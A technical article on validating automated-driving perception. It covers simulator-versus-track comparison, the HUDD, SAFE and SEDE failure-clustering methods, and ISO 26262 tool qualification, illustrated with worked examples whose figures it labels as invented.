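- Use of the environment, such as whether testers stay within its limits.

A good result at one level can't make up for a poor one at another. An accurate simulator can still give misleading results if a tester uses simulated fog that nobody has validated.

The standard can support evidence for Regulation No. 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. It also doesn't cover validating individual simulation models, such as those for sensors and vehicle dynamics. A vendor could therefore offer a qualified environment whose camera model still simulates glare incorrectly, and the carmaker would need separate evidence for that model. London reports that rFpro checked its lighting and fog against theory, and its camera model against both theory and measurements. Agreement with theory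 shows that the program follows the formula, but the carmaker still has to compare the result with its own camera.

Newer techniques may need further rules. A representative of Wayve, an automated driving developer that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that the company hoped it would cover the latest advances in simulation methods. The UNECE's draft guidance on the UN texts includes a framework for simulation credibility but adds no obligations. Authorities are also discussing virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones in other UN regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on this did not settle questions about credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins.

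### Comparing the simulator with the track

The rules set no threshold, so the team has to derive one from the claim it wants to support. Suppose the pedestrian brake must detect a person standing in the road from at least 25 metres away when the car is travelling at 50 km/h. The carmaker wants to use one simulator to support two claims. The first is that the car stops within the simulated distance once the software requests full braking on a dry road. The second is that the network detects the pedestrian in time, even against low sun. All the figures below are invented.

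Checking the braking claim means comparing the distance from the brake request to standstill, and checking the detection claim means comparing the distance at which the network first gives a stable detection. Collision counts alone are not enough because errors can cancel. If the simulated network detects people 3 metres too early and the simulated car takes 3 metres too long to stop, the collision count looks right even though both models are wrong.

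The team sets the tolerances before testing. The car needs about 16 metres to stop, so detection at 25 metres leaves 9 metres to spare. The team allows 3 metres of this for simulator error in the detection distance and 0.5 metres for error in the stopping distance. It keeps the rest for effects these tests don't cover, such as worn tyres.

The team then runs matched tests on a track and in the simulator. For each condition, it drives 40 runs on the track, using a dummy as the pedestrian, and measures the speed, the road surface and the position of the sun. It then enters these values into the simulator and runs 1,000 simulations per condition. The track runs should involve more than one car, day and set of clothes for the dummy, or they will understate the variation on the road. If the sun stays in the required low range for half an hour each morning and each run takes four minutes, the team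 can do seven low-sun runs per morning and needs six clear mornings to complete all 40.

The comparison has to include the spread of the results as well as the averages, because pedestrians are at risk in the unfavourable runs. Here, the team compares the value $q$ that only the worst 5% of runs exceed, or fall short of in the case of detection. It accepts the simulator for a claim if

$$|q_{\text{sim}}-q_{\text{track}}| + u \le \tau,$$

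where $u$ is the 95% uncertainty of the difference and $\tau$ is the tolerance. With only 40 track runs, the team can't read the 5% limit off directly, so it estimates the limit from the average and spread, assuming a bell-shaped distribution.

| Quantity at 50 km/h | Track: average, 5% limit | Simulator: average, 5% limit | Difference in 5% limits plus uncertainty | Tolerance | Fit for the claim? |
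|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance, dry road | 16.3 m, 17.0 m | 16.2 m, 16.8 m | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | Yes |
| Detection distance, sun overhead | 51.0 m, 47.7 m | 52.0 m, 49.5 m | 2.8 m | 3 m | Yes |
| Detection distance, low sun behind the pedestrian | 31.0 m, 21.1 m | 43.0 m, 38.1 m | 19.8 m | 3 m | No |

The simulator is fit for the braking claim but not for the low-sun claim. In low sun it would have produced a false pass, because even in its unfavourable runs the pedestrian is detected 38 metres away, whereas on the track more than 5% of detections come too late to meet the 25-metre requirement. The track average of 31 metres would also have hidden these late detections.

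The team can try to repair the camera model, for example by filming a test chart in front of a low sun and adding the scattered light that the simulated images lack. It must then repeat the comparison with new track runs, because a model adjusted to the old runs will naturally match them.

Until then, low-sun simulations still have some use. This simulator makes pedestrians too easy to see, so if the network misses someone in simulation, it will probably miss them in real low sun too. Such a failure is worth repeating on the track, but a pass in the same conditions is no evidence that the network would detect the pedestrian on the road. With a simulator that exaggerated glare, the opposite would be true.

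The results apply only to the conditions that the team compared. At 70 km/h, the car needs about 29 metres to stop, and hotter brakes or a stronger forward pitch could cause errors that don't appear at 50 km/h. The camera comparison does not yet cover a sun halfway up the sky. The team could repeat it at 40, 30 and 20 degrees to find where the simulator stops being reliable, and include that limit in the simulator's scope. If the limit were 30 degrees, the team could still search sun heights from 5 to 60 degrees, but only passes above 30 degrees could support the detection claim.

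## Finding the causes of failures

Even when a simulated failure also occurs on the track, the team doesn't know why the network failed. Several thousand images on which the network failed are of little use to a safety engineer, who needs a short list of triggering conditions, which are conditions in a driving scenario that set off hazardous behaviour, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. The traditional way to get this list is to look through all the images, but this is slow, and it's easy to overlook a cause that appears in only a few of them.

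Failures are easier to explain when they come from a simulator. The team knows the height of the sun and the colour of the coat in every run, so a program can learn which settings separate failures from passes. Camera recordings don't come with these settings. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at the University of Luxembourg worked with IEE, a supplier of in-car sensing systems, to develop three methods for such recordings, called HUDD, SAFE and SEDE. They tested the methods mostly on networks that monitor the driver, for example to work out where the driver is looking.

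### Grouping failures by what the network responded to

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduces HUDD, a method based on the idea that when a network fails on two images for the same reason, the same neurons drove both outputs.

1. For each failing image, HUDD traces the network's output back through the layers. It starts with the score of the chosen class and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions. In a simple layer, neuron $i$ receives the relevance
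$$R_i=\sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}^+}{\sum_j a_j w_{jk}^+}\,R_k,$$
where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{ik}^+$ is its weight towards neuron $k$ in the layer above (counting only positive weights), and $R_k$ is that neuron's relevance. The result is a table of relevance values, or heatmap, for every layer.
2. HUDD scales the heatmaps of each layer to a common range and calculates the distance between every pair of failing images $A$ and $B$:
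$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{\sum_{m,n}(A_{mn}-B_{mn})^2}.$$
3. It starts with one cluster per image and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variation. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which further splitting hardly reduces the average distance within them.
4. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the smallest average distance within clusters.
5. Engineers look at about five images from each cluster and name what they have in common.

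The score HUDD uses to select a layer favours layers with many clusters. The weights in its average already add up to 1, but the published formula also divides by the number of clusters, so a layer with 20 clusters scores twice as well as a layer with 10 clusters whose images are just as similar. The score also favours small layers, because distances grow with the number of neurons. A team that programs HUDD itself should look at the clusters from several layers before accepting the automatic choice.

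IEE's gaze network sorts images of eyes into eight directions. The clusters of its failures included eyes close to the border between two directions, eyes looking straight ahead and closed eyes. The network had no class for the last two. Another cluster contained unlikely face positions from the simulator. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) sets out different remedies for these causes. More training images or a second camera at another angle can help with borderline cases. A missing class requires a change to the network, and unrealistic faces require a change to the simulator.

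The researchers checked the clusters using simulated images, for which they knew settings such as the angle of the head. They counted a cluster as explained if its images had similar values for a setting, near a value known to be difficult. This was true of 87% of clusters for the gaze network, 88% for head pose and 57% for a network that recognises closed eyes. Some of the remaining clusters had an obvious common feature that the simulator had no setting for. For example, the images in two head-pose clusters showed white teeth, which were absent from the training images.

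HUDD also selects images for retraining, picking those with heatmaps closest to the clusters from a pool of new, unlabelled images. Engineers label these and retrain the network on them together with the original data. HUDD duplicates images from small clusters so that rare causes get as much weight as common ones. For comparison, the researchers labelled the same number of images drawn at random from the pool, and retrained the network either on all of them or only on those it had got wrong.

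| Network | Failing images | Clusters | Share inspected, at five per cluster | Accuracy before | Accuracy with HUDD | Accuracy with the better random method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Eyes open or closed | 506 | 14 | 13.8% | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
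| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

Most of the improvement came from adding new images, not from choosing them with HUDD. The landmark network gained 30 percentage points with HUDD and 29 with random images. For that network and the head-pose network, the pool contained two faces that were absent from the original training data, which probably helped every method. HUDD's advantage was between 0.3 and 2.1 points, and even that may overstate its benefit. The clusters came from failures in the test set, so HUDD chose training images that resembled the hardest test images. The researchers then measured the improvement on the same test set.

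The reduction in inspection work is easier to believe. Computing the clusters took between 40 minutes and 14 hours, so a team can leave the computation running overnight.

### Grouping failures by appearance

HUDD needs access to the network's internals, which a supplier may withhold, and engineers must adapt the relevance calculation to each type of layer. In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems with SAFE, which groups failing images by how they look. SAFE passes each image through VGG16, a public network trained on everyday photographs, and records 512 numbers that describe the image's features. It then reduces these to 256 using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

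The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, then looks for crowded regions. If an image has at least a minimum number of others within a distance $\varepsilon$, it is a core point. Core points within $\varepsilon$ of each other form a cluster together with their neighbours, and any image that is not near a core point counts as noise. To set $\varepsilon$, SAFE sorts the distances from each image to its nearest neighbour and takes the value at which they start to rise sharply. It then tries several minimum numbers and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette,

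$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is an image's average distance to the others in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the clusters are well separated. For the head-pose network's 1,580 failures, this gave a minimum of nine images and 20 clusters.

With that minimum, a cause behind only six failures could not form its own cluster, and its images would probably be labelled as noise. Someone should therefore check the noise too, because six missed wheelchair users could matter more than a large cluster of harmless errors.

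The paper also incorrectly describes how SAFE shrinks images from 640 × 480 to 224 × 224 pixels. The function it specifies only rearranges the stored values, so it cannot produce the smaller image, which holds far fewer of them. Anyone programming the method from the paper can use an ordinary image-scaling function instead.

A team testing a pedestrian detector should also crop each image around the missed pedestrian, because otherwise SAFE may group the failures by street. The crop should leave a wide margin, since something in the background, such as low sun, may have caused the failure.

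### Comparing 99 combinations

HUDD and SAFE each combine a way of describing images with a clustering algorithm. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) tested 99 such combinations on six networks. Four of the networks monitored gaze, closed eyes, head pose and seat occupancy inside the car. The other two used real road images to predict the steering angle and the positions of other cars.

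Nobody knows all the true causes of a network's ordinary failures, so the researchers created failures with known ones. They took images that a network handled correctly and added a change that made it fail, such as sunglasses, darkness, blur or a hand in front of the face. This gave 29 pairs of a network and a cause. They mixed these images with ordinary failures and measured the purity of each cluster $C$,

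$$P_C=\max_f \frac{|C_f|}{|C|},$$

where $C_f$ contains the cluster's images with cause $f$. A combination found a cause if at least 90% of the images in some cluster had it. In a further experiment with varying numbers of images, a cause counted as rare if it accounted for less than 18% of the failures.

| Image description and clustering | Average purity | Causes found, of 29 | Rare causes found | Clusters to inspect |
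|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 85% | 174 |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 | 71% | 179 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 82% | 161 |
| VGG16, K-means | 93.2% | 17 | 51% | 19 |

UMAP condenses the description while keeping similar images close together. K-means, a simpler clustering algorithm, produced far fewer clusters but missed 12 of the 29 causes. Attaoui and colleagues recommended the first combination because it worked best for rare causes, but no combination did well on causes behind less than 5% of the failures.

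Heatmaps did worse overall on the added causes. The researchers suggest that blur and darkness affect the whole image, so the heatmap depends more on which part of the face the network used than on the blur itself. But on ordinary failures of the gaze, closed-eye and head-pose networks, heatmaps combined with UMAP and DBSCAN gave the purest clusters, with a purity of 92% compared with 87% for VGG16. This combination found 91% of the known causes and VGG16 found all of them, although a cause only had to be the most common one in a cluster to count as found. A team with access to the weights could reasonably run both methods.

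The reported 91% saving in inspection effort for the VGG16 combination is based on the generous assumption that viewing a whole cluster as a short animation takes no more work than viewing a single image. In a user study on SAFE, people needed five images per cluster to identify the cause. At that rate, engineers would look at up to 870 of the 1,990 images with added causes, a saving of about 56%. They would also have to notice that about six clusters belong to each cause. If they don't merge these clusters, every cause will look rarer than it is.

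### Deriving rules with a simulator

An engineer still has to describe each cluster, and may notice that the drivers' heads are turned but miss that the light always comes from one side. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) proposed SEDE, which uses a simulator to derive the description.

SEDE starts with HUDD's clusters of real failing images. An evolutionary search then varies the simulator's settings to produce images that belong to a cluster. An image belongs if

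$$\frac{d(\text{image},\ \text{medoid})}{\text{radius}}\le 1,$$

where the medoid is the cluster's most central image, the radius is the distance from it to the farthest member, and $d$ is the distance between heatmaps. The search also makes the settings of these images as varied as possible, so that a feature they all share is less likely to be a coincidence. A second search looks for failing images near each of them, and a third for passing images as close as possible to the failing ones. Finally, a rule-learning program compares the failing and passing images and produces conditions such as "head turned by more than 50 degrees".

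The program omits any setting whose range is the same for failing and passing images. SEDE adds these settings back, using the lowest and highest values among the failures, because they may still describe something all the failures share, such as people looking up. Engineers should treat the added limits with caution, since they may reflect only which images the search happened to produce.

The researchers tested SEDE on one network for facial landmarks and two for head pose, all trained largely on simulated faces and tested on real ones. HUDD produced 31 clusters, and the search could create matching images for 27. For one of those 27, it found no failing images, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator couldn't draw. Accuracy fell by up to 80% within the conditions that the rules describe. Retraining with simulated images from those conditions raised accuracy by up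 to 18 percentage points.

The real test images for head pose all showed the same person, so some of those clusters may describe that person more than drivers in general. SEDE is also slow, as its three searches took 80 hours with the simpler simulator and 400 with the more detailed one, apparently for each cluster.

### Descriptions written by newer models

The performance results from these experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because VGG16 dates from 2014 and the 99 combinations included no vision-language model (a model that processes images and text together). Such a model can take over part of the naming. An engineer gives it images from a cluster and similar images that the network handled correctly, and asks how the two sets differ. SeFaR, the image-editing method from 2026, already uses a model in much this way.

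Written descriptions can cover causes that have no simulator setting, such as jewellery, and they don't need 80 hours of search. But the model will produce a fluent description even of a cluster that has no common cause. To test a description, the team can have the model sort new images into those that match it and those that don't, without access to the network's results. If the network fails about equally often on both groups, the description is wrong or irrelevant.

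### From a cluster of closed eyes to a decision

Suppose a car steers itself on motorways while the driver supervises, and a camera checks that the driver is watching the road. A network classifies the driver's gaze into IEE's eight directions, and the software treats "top centre" as looking at the road. One cluster contains 120 images of closed eyes. The figures in this example are invented.

**Confirming the cause.** The team finds closed eyes in 112 of the 120 images, but in only 1% of the images the network classified correctly. It then simulates 500 faces looking away from the road, once with the eyes open and once with them closed. The network outputs "top centre" for 10 of the faces with open eyes and 340 of those with closed eyes. Only the eyes differed between the two versions, so closing them causes the error.

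**Stating the triggering condition.** "Closed eyes" is too broad a condition, because everyone blinks. The hazard arises when the driver's eyes stay closed for more than two seconds while the car is steering itself and the system gives no warning. The team needs recordings of drivers to estimate how often this condition occurs, because the share of closed eyes in the test set depends on how the set was assembled.

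**Estimating frequency and severity.** In these recordings, such a closure occurs once in 200 hours of assisted driving, and the network reports "top centre" throughout 60% of them. The car needs the driver's help during one closure in 1,000. The rate of dangerous events is therefore

$$\frac{1}{200}\times0.6\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=3\times10^{-6}\text{ per hour},$$

or one in about 333,000 hours. At motorway speed, the result could be fatal. If the carmaker tolerates one such event in 10 million hours, it has to reduce the rate by a factor of 30.

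Not every common failure deserves this much work. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a bag in a child seat for a child. This may happen often, but it causes a false alarm, not a hazard.

**Choosing a remedy.** The team compares four options.

| Option | Assumed effect | Remaining rate |
|---|---|---|
| More images, same eight classes | None, since no class is correct for a closed eye | 1 in 333,000 hours |
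| New class for closed eyes | Missed closures fall from 60% to 3% | 1 in 6.7 million hours |
| Monitor: a second network that checks for closed eyes | Catches 90% of the closures that the gaze network misses | 1 in 3.3 million hours |
| Narrower ODD: daytime only | Halves the number of long closures | 1 in 667,000 hours |

No single option meets the limit, but the new class and the monitor together do if the monitor catches at least one in three of the closures that the improved gaze network still misses. This is much less than the 90% in the table, but the two networks share a camera, and sunglasses could make both fail. The team therefore has to measure the monitor's catch rate for these missed closures on drivers wearing sunglasses as well.

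The new class could also cause false warnings. Fahmy and colleagues found that one type of cluster for IEE's closed-eye network was characterised by narrow eyes. If the new class mistakes narrow eyes for closed ones, the car will keep warning drivers who are wide awake, and some of them will stop taking the warnings seriously. Drivers with narrow eyes need their own data slice and pass criterion.

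### When the cause is wrong

A cluster can contain failures with different causes. In the comparison of 99 combinations, the recommended one reached an average purity of only 80% on the seat-occupancy network, so about one image in five failed for a different reason from the rest of its cluster. A failure can also have two causes at once. A pedestrian detector might miss 4% of people in low sun and 3% of people in pale coats, but 40% of people in pale coats against low sun. A team that records only "low sun" as the cause will underestimate the danger to people in pale coats against low sun and overestimate it for most others. Testing all four combinations of sun and coat would reveal the combined effect.

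Engineers can also see causes that aren't there. Suppose they look at five images from a meaningless cluster and consider 20 unrelated features, each present in half of all images. The chance that all five images share at least one of these features is

$$1-\left(1-0.5^5\right)^{20}=47\%.$$

Five images can suggest a cause but not confirm it. The team should write down the suspected cause, then have someone who doesn't know which images failed count how often it appears in the rest of the cluster and among the images that passed.

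Sometimes a failure comes from an earlier network or from wrong labels rather than from the network under analysis. In one of the designs IEE considered, a first network locates the eyes and crops the image, and two others then determine the gaze. If the first network crops the wrong area, the gaze result is wrong, but retraining the gaze networks would not fix the cause. To check the cropping, engineers can crop the failing images by hand and run the gaze networks again. Wrong labels can also look like network failures, so engineers should check the labels of each cluster before retraining on it.

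A failure from a test drive may disappear when engineers replay the recorded image. The cause could be a late frame, data corrupted in transmission or a difference between the network in the car and the one in the laboratory. Such an image doesn't belong in a cluster, because its content may have nothing to do with the failure. The team should list these cases separately, with the raw sensor data, timing and software version for each, and look for patterns in these records. The three Luxembourg methods can't help here, because they all start from images that the network reliably gets wrong when tested on its own.

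Retraining a network to remove one cause of failure can introduce another. Both random methods slightly lowered the accuracy of IEE's gaze network, from 95.95% to about 95.8%. HUDD raised it by 0.28 points, a net gain of about 370 correct answers among 132,630 test images. HUDD could have repaired 370 failures and caused none, or repaired 1,370 and caused 1,000. Fahmy and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, so readers can't tell how many new failures there were. A team should compare the old and new networks image by image and cluster the new failures separately. In the motorway example, 1,000 new failures spread over all eight directions might be tolerable, but not 1,000 in which the network classifies drivers looking at their phones as looking "top centre".

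## Qualifying the test tools

A program usually counts the failures of the old and new networks and decides whether a test has passed. This test tool never runs in the car, so it can't cause ghost braking itself, but it can overlook a missed pedestrian or report a pass for a test that never ran. The carmaker may then release a network that should have failed and been repaired.

Clause 11 of ISO 26262 part 8 covers tool qualification. It applies when a safety activity relies on a tool's output and nobody checks that output, so a team can either check the output or show that the tool deserves confidence. According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), the user of a tool is fully responsible for qualifying it, and the qualification holds only for one specific application.

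### From possible errors to a confidence level

The team starts by writing a plan for what it will use the tool for. Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* lists what this plan must contain: the tool's identity, configuration, use case and execution environment, the highest ASIL involved, and the qualification methods.

The team then rates tool impact (TI) and tool error detection (TD). The impact is TI1 if a malfunction of the tool cannot introduce a safety-related error or leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Error detection is TD1 if the team has high confidence that it would prevent or detect the malfunction, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise. The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

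| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher TCL number means less confidence in the tool, and only tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need qualification. Siemens stresses that the level depends on both the tool and how a team uses it, so the same program can be TCL1 in one project and TCL3 in another.

For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four qualification methods. It marks each as "recommended" or "highly recommended", depending on the ASIL.

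| Method | What the team needs | Highly recommended at TCL2 for | Highly recommended at TCL3 for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Records of comparable use of the same version, including its malfunctions | ASIL A to C | ASIL A and B |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Evidence that the developers followed a suitable process | ASIL A to C | ASIL A and B |
| Validation of the tool | Tests against the tool's own requirements, including abnormal conditions | ASIL D | ASIL C and D |
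| Development according to a safety standard | Evidence that the developers applied the relevant parts of such a standard | ASIL D | ASIL C and D |

The difference between TCL2 and TCL3 therefore matters only at ASIL C. At every other ASIL, the recommendations are the same.

A tool's TCL depends on what its errors could do and whether anyone would notice them. Teams sometimes treat TCL1 as the goal. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* calls this a misconception, because a tool at TCL2 or TCL3 is acceptable once the team has qualified it. It is also a mistake to read the level as a mark of quality. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) gives the example of a machine-learning framework with a well-defined development process, thousands of installations, extensive unit tests and an independent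 validation suite, and concludes that these allow it to "achieve TCL2". They are good evidence for qualifying the framework, but they don't determine its TCL.

### Rating a fog generator

Suppose a team wants to use a research prototype for the fog test of the hypothetical pedestrian brake. The prototype is written in Python on PyTorch, an open-source framework for building and running neural networks. It adds fog to 1,000 recorded images, shifts some of them to imitate the car's nose dipping, runs the network on them and counts the pedestrians it misses. The network passes at a given visibility if it misses at most 56. The requirement behind the test is rated ASIL C.

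Every error in the table could hide a missed pedestrian, so each has a tool impact of TI2. Without extra checks, the team has no reason to expect to notice any of these errors, so each is rated TD3 and the prototype TCL3.

| Possible error | How it could hide a miss | Added check | Detection with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label after a transformation | The prototype shifts the image and drops the label of anyone near the edge | A second program recalculates every label | TD1 |
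| Silently skipped tests | The prototype moves on when it can't process a file | The team compares the list of planned tests with the list of results | TD1 |
| Wrong score | The prototype accepts boxes that overlap by 5% instead of 50% | The second program recalculates every result from the saved boxes | TD1 |
| Wrong fog | An incorrect constant makes the fog too thin | The second program compares the contrast in each image with the fog formula | TD1 |
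| Changed library version | An update alters how the prototype shrinks images, which makes people easier to find | The software compares all installed libraries with a stored list before each campaign and reruns reference images | TD1 |

Skipped tests are especially dangerous because they are rarely random. In the earlier fog example, the network missed 83 pedestrians at a visibility of 100 metres and failed. Suppose the prototype can't process 60 of the images because the lidar received too few reflections from dark coats, and 40 of the 83 missed pedestrians are in those images. The prototype then reports 43 misses, and the network passes.

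Checking a sample by eye takes less work than writing a second program, but is often too weak. At a visibility of 200 metres, the network missed 48 pedestrians, so nine hidden misses would change the verdict. If nine of the 1,000 labels are wrong, inspecting 100 at random gives only a 61% chance of finding any of them. Inspecting about 280 raises the chance to 95%. A sample of 100 might justify TD2, which would make the prototype TCL2. At ASIL C, TCL2 helps little, because the methods highly recommended for it depend on a history of use or an orderly development process, and a research prototype usually has neither. With all the checks in the table, the prototype reaches TCL1 and needs no qualification.

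This works only if the second program is independent. If both programs call the same function to calculate how far two boxes overlap, a bug in that function will give both the same wrong answer. Someone other than the person adapting the prototype should write the second program from the written requirements, without PyTorch. The safety argument then depends largely on that program, so the team should test it too. A few hundred lines of arithmetic are much easier to test than the prototype and its framework because engineers can work out the expected results by hand.

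The 2019 paper predicted that errors in machine-learning test tools would be hard to detect by other means and that the tools would likely be rated TCL2 or TCL3. The fog test is an exception because every image has a known correct answer. But when a search for failing scenarios finds nothing, the team cannot use a second program to check whether there were any to find.

Such a search tool needs validation if a safety claim relies on it. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) validated an existing verification tool by running it on a set of test cases, and argued that a subset of cases is sufficient because the aim is to prove the tool's accuracy. For a search tool, the team could damage 20 copies of the network so that each fails under a different known condition, and count how many of these faults the search finds. Finding all 20 would show with 95%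 confidence that the tool finds at least 86% of similar faults. This figure may be too high for natural faults, which are often harder to find than planted ones.

### Runs that don't repeat

A tool that gives a different answer each time is hard to qualify. Random seeds are the simplest cause, but recording them doesn't solve every problem. Suppose a generator splits its work among four processes that all start from the same seed. Each produces the same 250 images, which a count of distinct images would reveal. The report lists 1,000 tests without a failure, which would support an error rate below about 1 in 330, but 250 distinct images only support a rate below about 1 in 83.

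Graphics processors cause smaller differences. They divide a long sum among many units, and the order in which they add the parts can vary from run to run. With the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, because it rounds the 1 away, and 1 if it subtracts first. A detection close to the confidence threshold can therefore appear in one run and disappear in the next. PyTorch has a setting that enforces repeatable calculations. It usually slows them down, and results can still change with another model of graphics processor.

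The team can check whether variation between runs affects the verdict by running the 1,000 fog images ten times. If the misses range from 47 to 50, the network passes every time. If they range from 54 to 58, the verdict depends on which run the team reports, so the team should decide beforehand to use the worst run.

In an evolutionary search, a tiny difference that changes which scenario survives the first generation may change all later generations. Requiring the whole search to repeat exactly is therefore impractical on many systems. It is enough to save every scenario or image the search generates, so that a separate program can repeat each test. The team should also report the results for all the seeds it tried, not just the seed that found the fewest failures.

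To keep the software unchanged, the team can store it in a container, a package that holds the program and exact versions of its libraries. The graphics driver normally stays outside the container, so the team must record it separately and may need to keep a suitable computer. A frozen environment also keeps old security holes, which is a good reason to disconnect it from the network.

Freezing preserves errors in the framework as well. *Scalpel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors by assembling test networks from parts of real ones and running each in both a training framework and the framework used in the vehicle. In the open-source driving system Apollo, it found 16 crashes, ten of which developers confirmed, and 21 numerical errors, meaning invalid or inconsistent numbers. The causes of the numerical errors included rounding, randomness and functions that the two frameworks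 implemented differently. In Autoware, another open-source system, it found nine crashes and 16 numerical errors. Because the test networks were altered to provoke errors, these counts don't show how often an ordinary pedestrian detector would be affected.

A certificate isn't enough to qualify a tool. Autoware runs its networks on TensorRT, software from the chipmaker Nvidia. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unchanged adoption of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, uses TensorRT as its example of a certified tool. The certificate may cover a different version or use from the ones that Zou and colleagues tested, and a carmaker has to check whether it does. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to identify differences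 between the development environment and the one in the car and to evaluate their effect on safety. For the fog test, the team can run the saved images on the car's own computer and compare the detections.

### Four ways to use a prototype

A team can use a research method without qualifying the code that came with it. The table compares four options in person-weeks. The figures are invented and assume six updates during the vehicle project.

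| Option | Before first use | Per update | Total | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualify the prototype | 25 | 5 | 55 | The team must write the missing requirements and test other people's code |
| Rewrite the method and qualify the new code | 35 | 2 | 47 | The new version may not perform as well as the published one |
| Buy a commercial tool | 6 | 1 | 12, plus licence fees | The tool may not include the method |
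| Let the prototype suggest tests, which a qualified tool then runs | 8 | 1 | 14 | A search that finds nothing supports no safety claim |

Qualifying the prototype requires validating it against a specification of what the tool must do for every input, which a paper does not provide. This option looks cheapest to researchers because the code already exists, but the specification still has to be written. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) pointed out that software for automated vehicles relies heavily on open-source tools and libraries whose developers did not follow ISO 26262. If the prototype's developers have abandoned the code, the carmaker has to fix errors and publish a list of known ones itself.

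A commercial supplier can provide a qualification kit containing a description of the tool's functions, its requirements, user instructions, error messages and test reports. The carmaker still has to confirm that its use of the tool matches the use described in the kit. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) lists tools as "Qualified TCL 3 up to ASIL D", which presumably means that the qualification meets the strictest demands. This rating does not show whether a tool can find the failures of a particular network.

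For most search methods, it is best to start by using the prototype only to suggest scenarios and a qualified tool to run and judge them. Suppose the prototype suggests a pedestrian in a dark coat at 22 metres. The qualified tool builds the scene, works out the correct answer and judges the result, so a wrong label or score in the prototype can't enter the evidence. As long as no safety claim depends on the prototype having found every hazardous scenario, its tool impact is TI1 and its tool confidence level is TCL1. This classification no longer holds if someone later writes in the safety case that the search found no further hazardous scenarios, because that claim relies on the prototype.

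Licences affect this choice too. If the carmaker has to maintain the code, it needs the right to change it. Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes a program to provide its source code, and sending a container to a supplier may count as distribution. The legal department should check the licence terms before the team builds a private extension into the prototype.

### Tools that learn

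Werling and colleagues observe that under ISO/PAS 8800 the focus of safety work shifts from the implementation to data and tools. Yet the clause on tools, clause 15, is only about five pages long according to ISO's published contents list, with separate parts on AI development frameworks, on tools for the AI safety life cycle, and on training and evaluating models. According to Tudoor's *Tool Management for Compliance*, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 both build on the procedure in ISO 26262, and neither gives much detail. ISO 21448 also covers how well simulators represent the real world, which the comparison with track tests addresses. Ansys expects a future standard, ISO 22440, to consolidate clause 15.

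ISO/IEC TR 5469 has two usage levels, B1 and B2, for AI that serves only as a development tool. ISO/PAS 8800 describes its guidance as relevant to AI that performs a vehicle function or acts as a safety mechanism, and names levels A1, A2 and C for these uses. This leaves a gap for generative models used in testing, such as a diffusion model that generates test images, because they do neither.

The older procedure fits such a model badly because it is designed to find malfunctions. An image generator can work as its developers intended and still never draw a wheelchair user, just as a perception network can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning. Validas' *Tool Qualification for High-Risk AI Applications* notes that ISO/PAS 8800 highlights data properties and links assurance to confidence in tools. A team could combine the two by treating each data property as a class of tool error. Under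 "completeness", for example, it would list missing wheelchair users as a possible error, rate how likely that error is to be detected and add a check, such as counting the types of people in the images. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) goes further and requires validation of the whole workflow that generates synthetic data, including a comparison with real data. Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800* also refers to VDE-AR 2842-61, a German application rule with test methods and metrics specific to AI.

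Language models raise the same problem when they judge results. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (Abboush, 2026) adapted four families of small open models to diagnose faults from written descriptions of sensor behaviour. On a petrol engine with six types of injected fault, the smallest model matched the largest with an accuracy of 81.6%, while another of similar size failed to learn the task. Larger models may do better. At this accuracy, almost one diagnosis in five is wrong. That is acceptable if an engineer uses the diagnosis to decide where to look first, but dangerous if the model can close a failure report on its own. It could then hide a real fault, which would raise its tool impact from TI1 to TI2.

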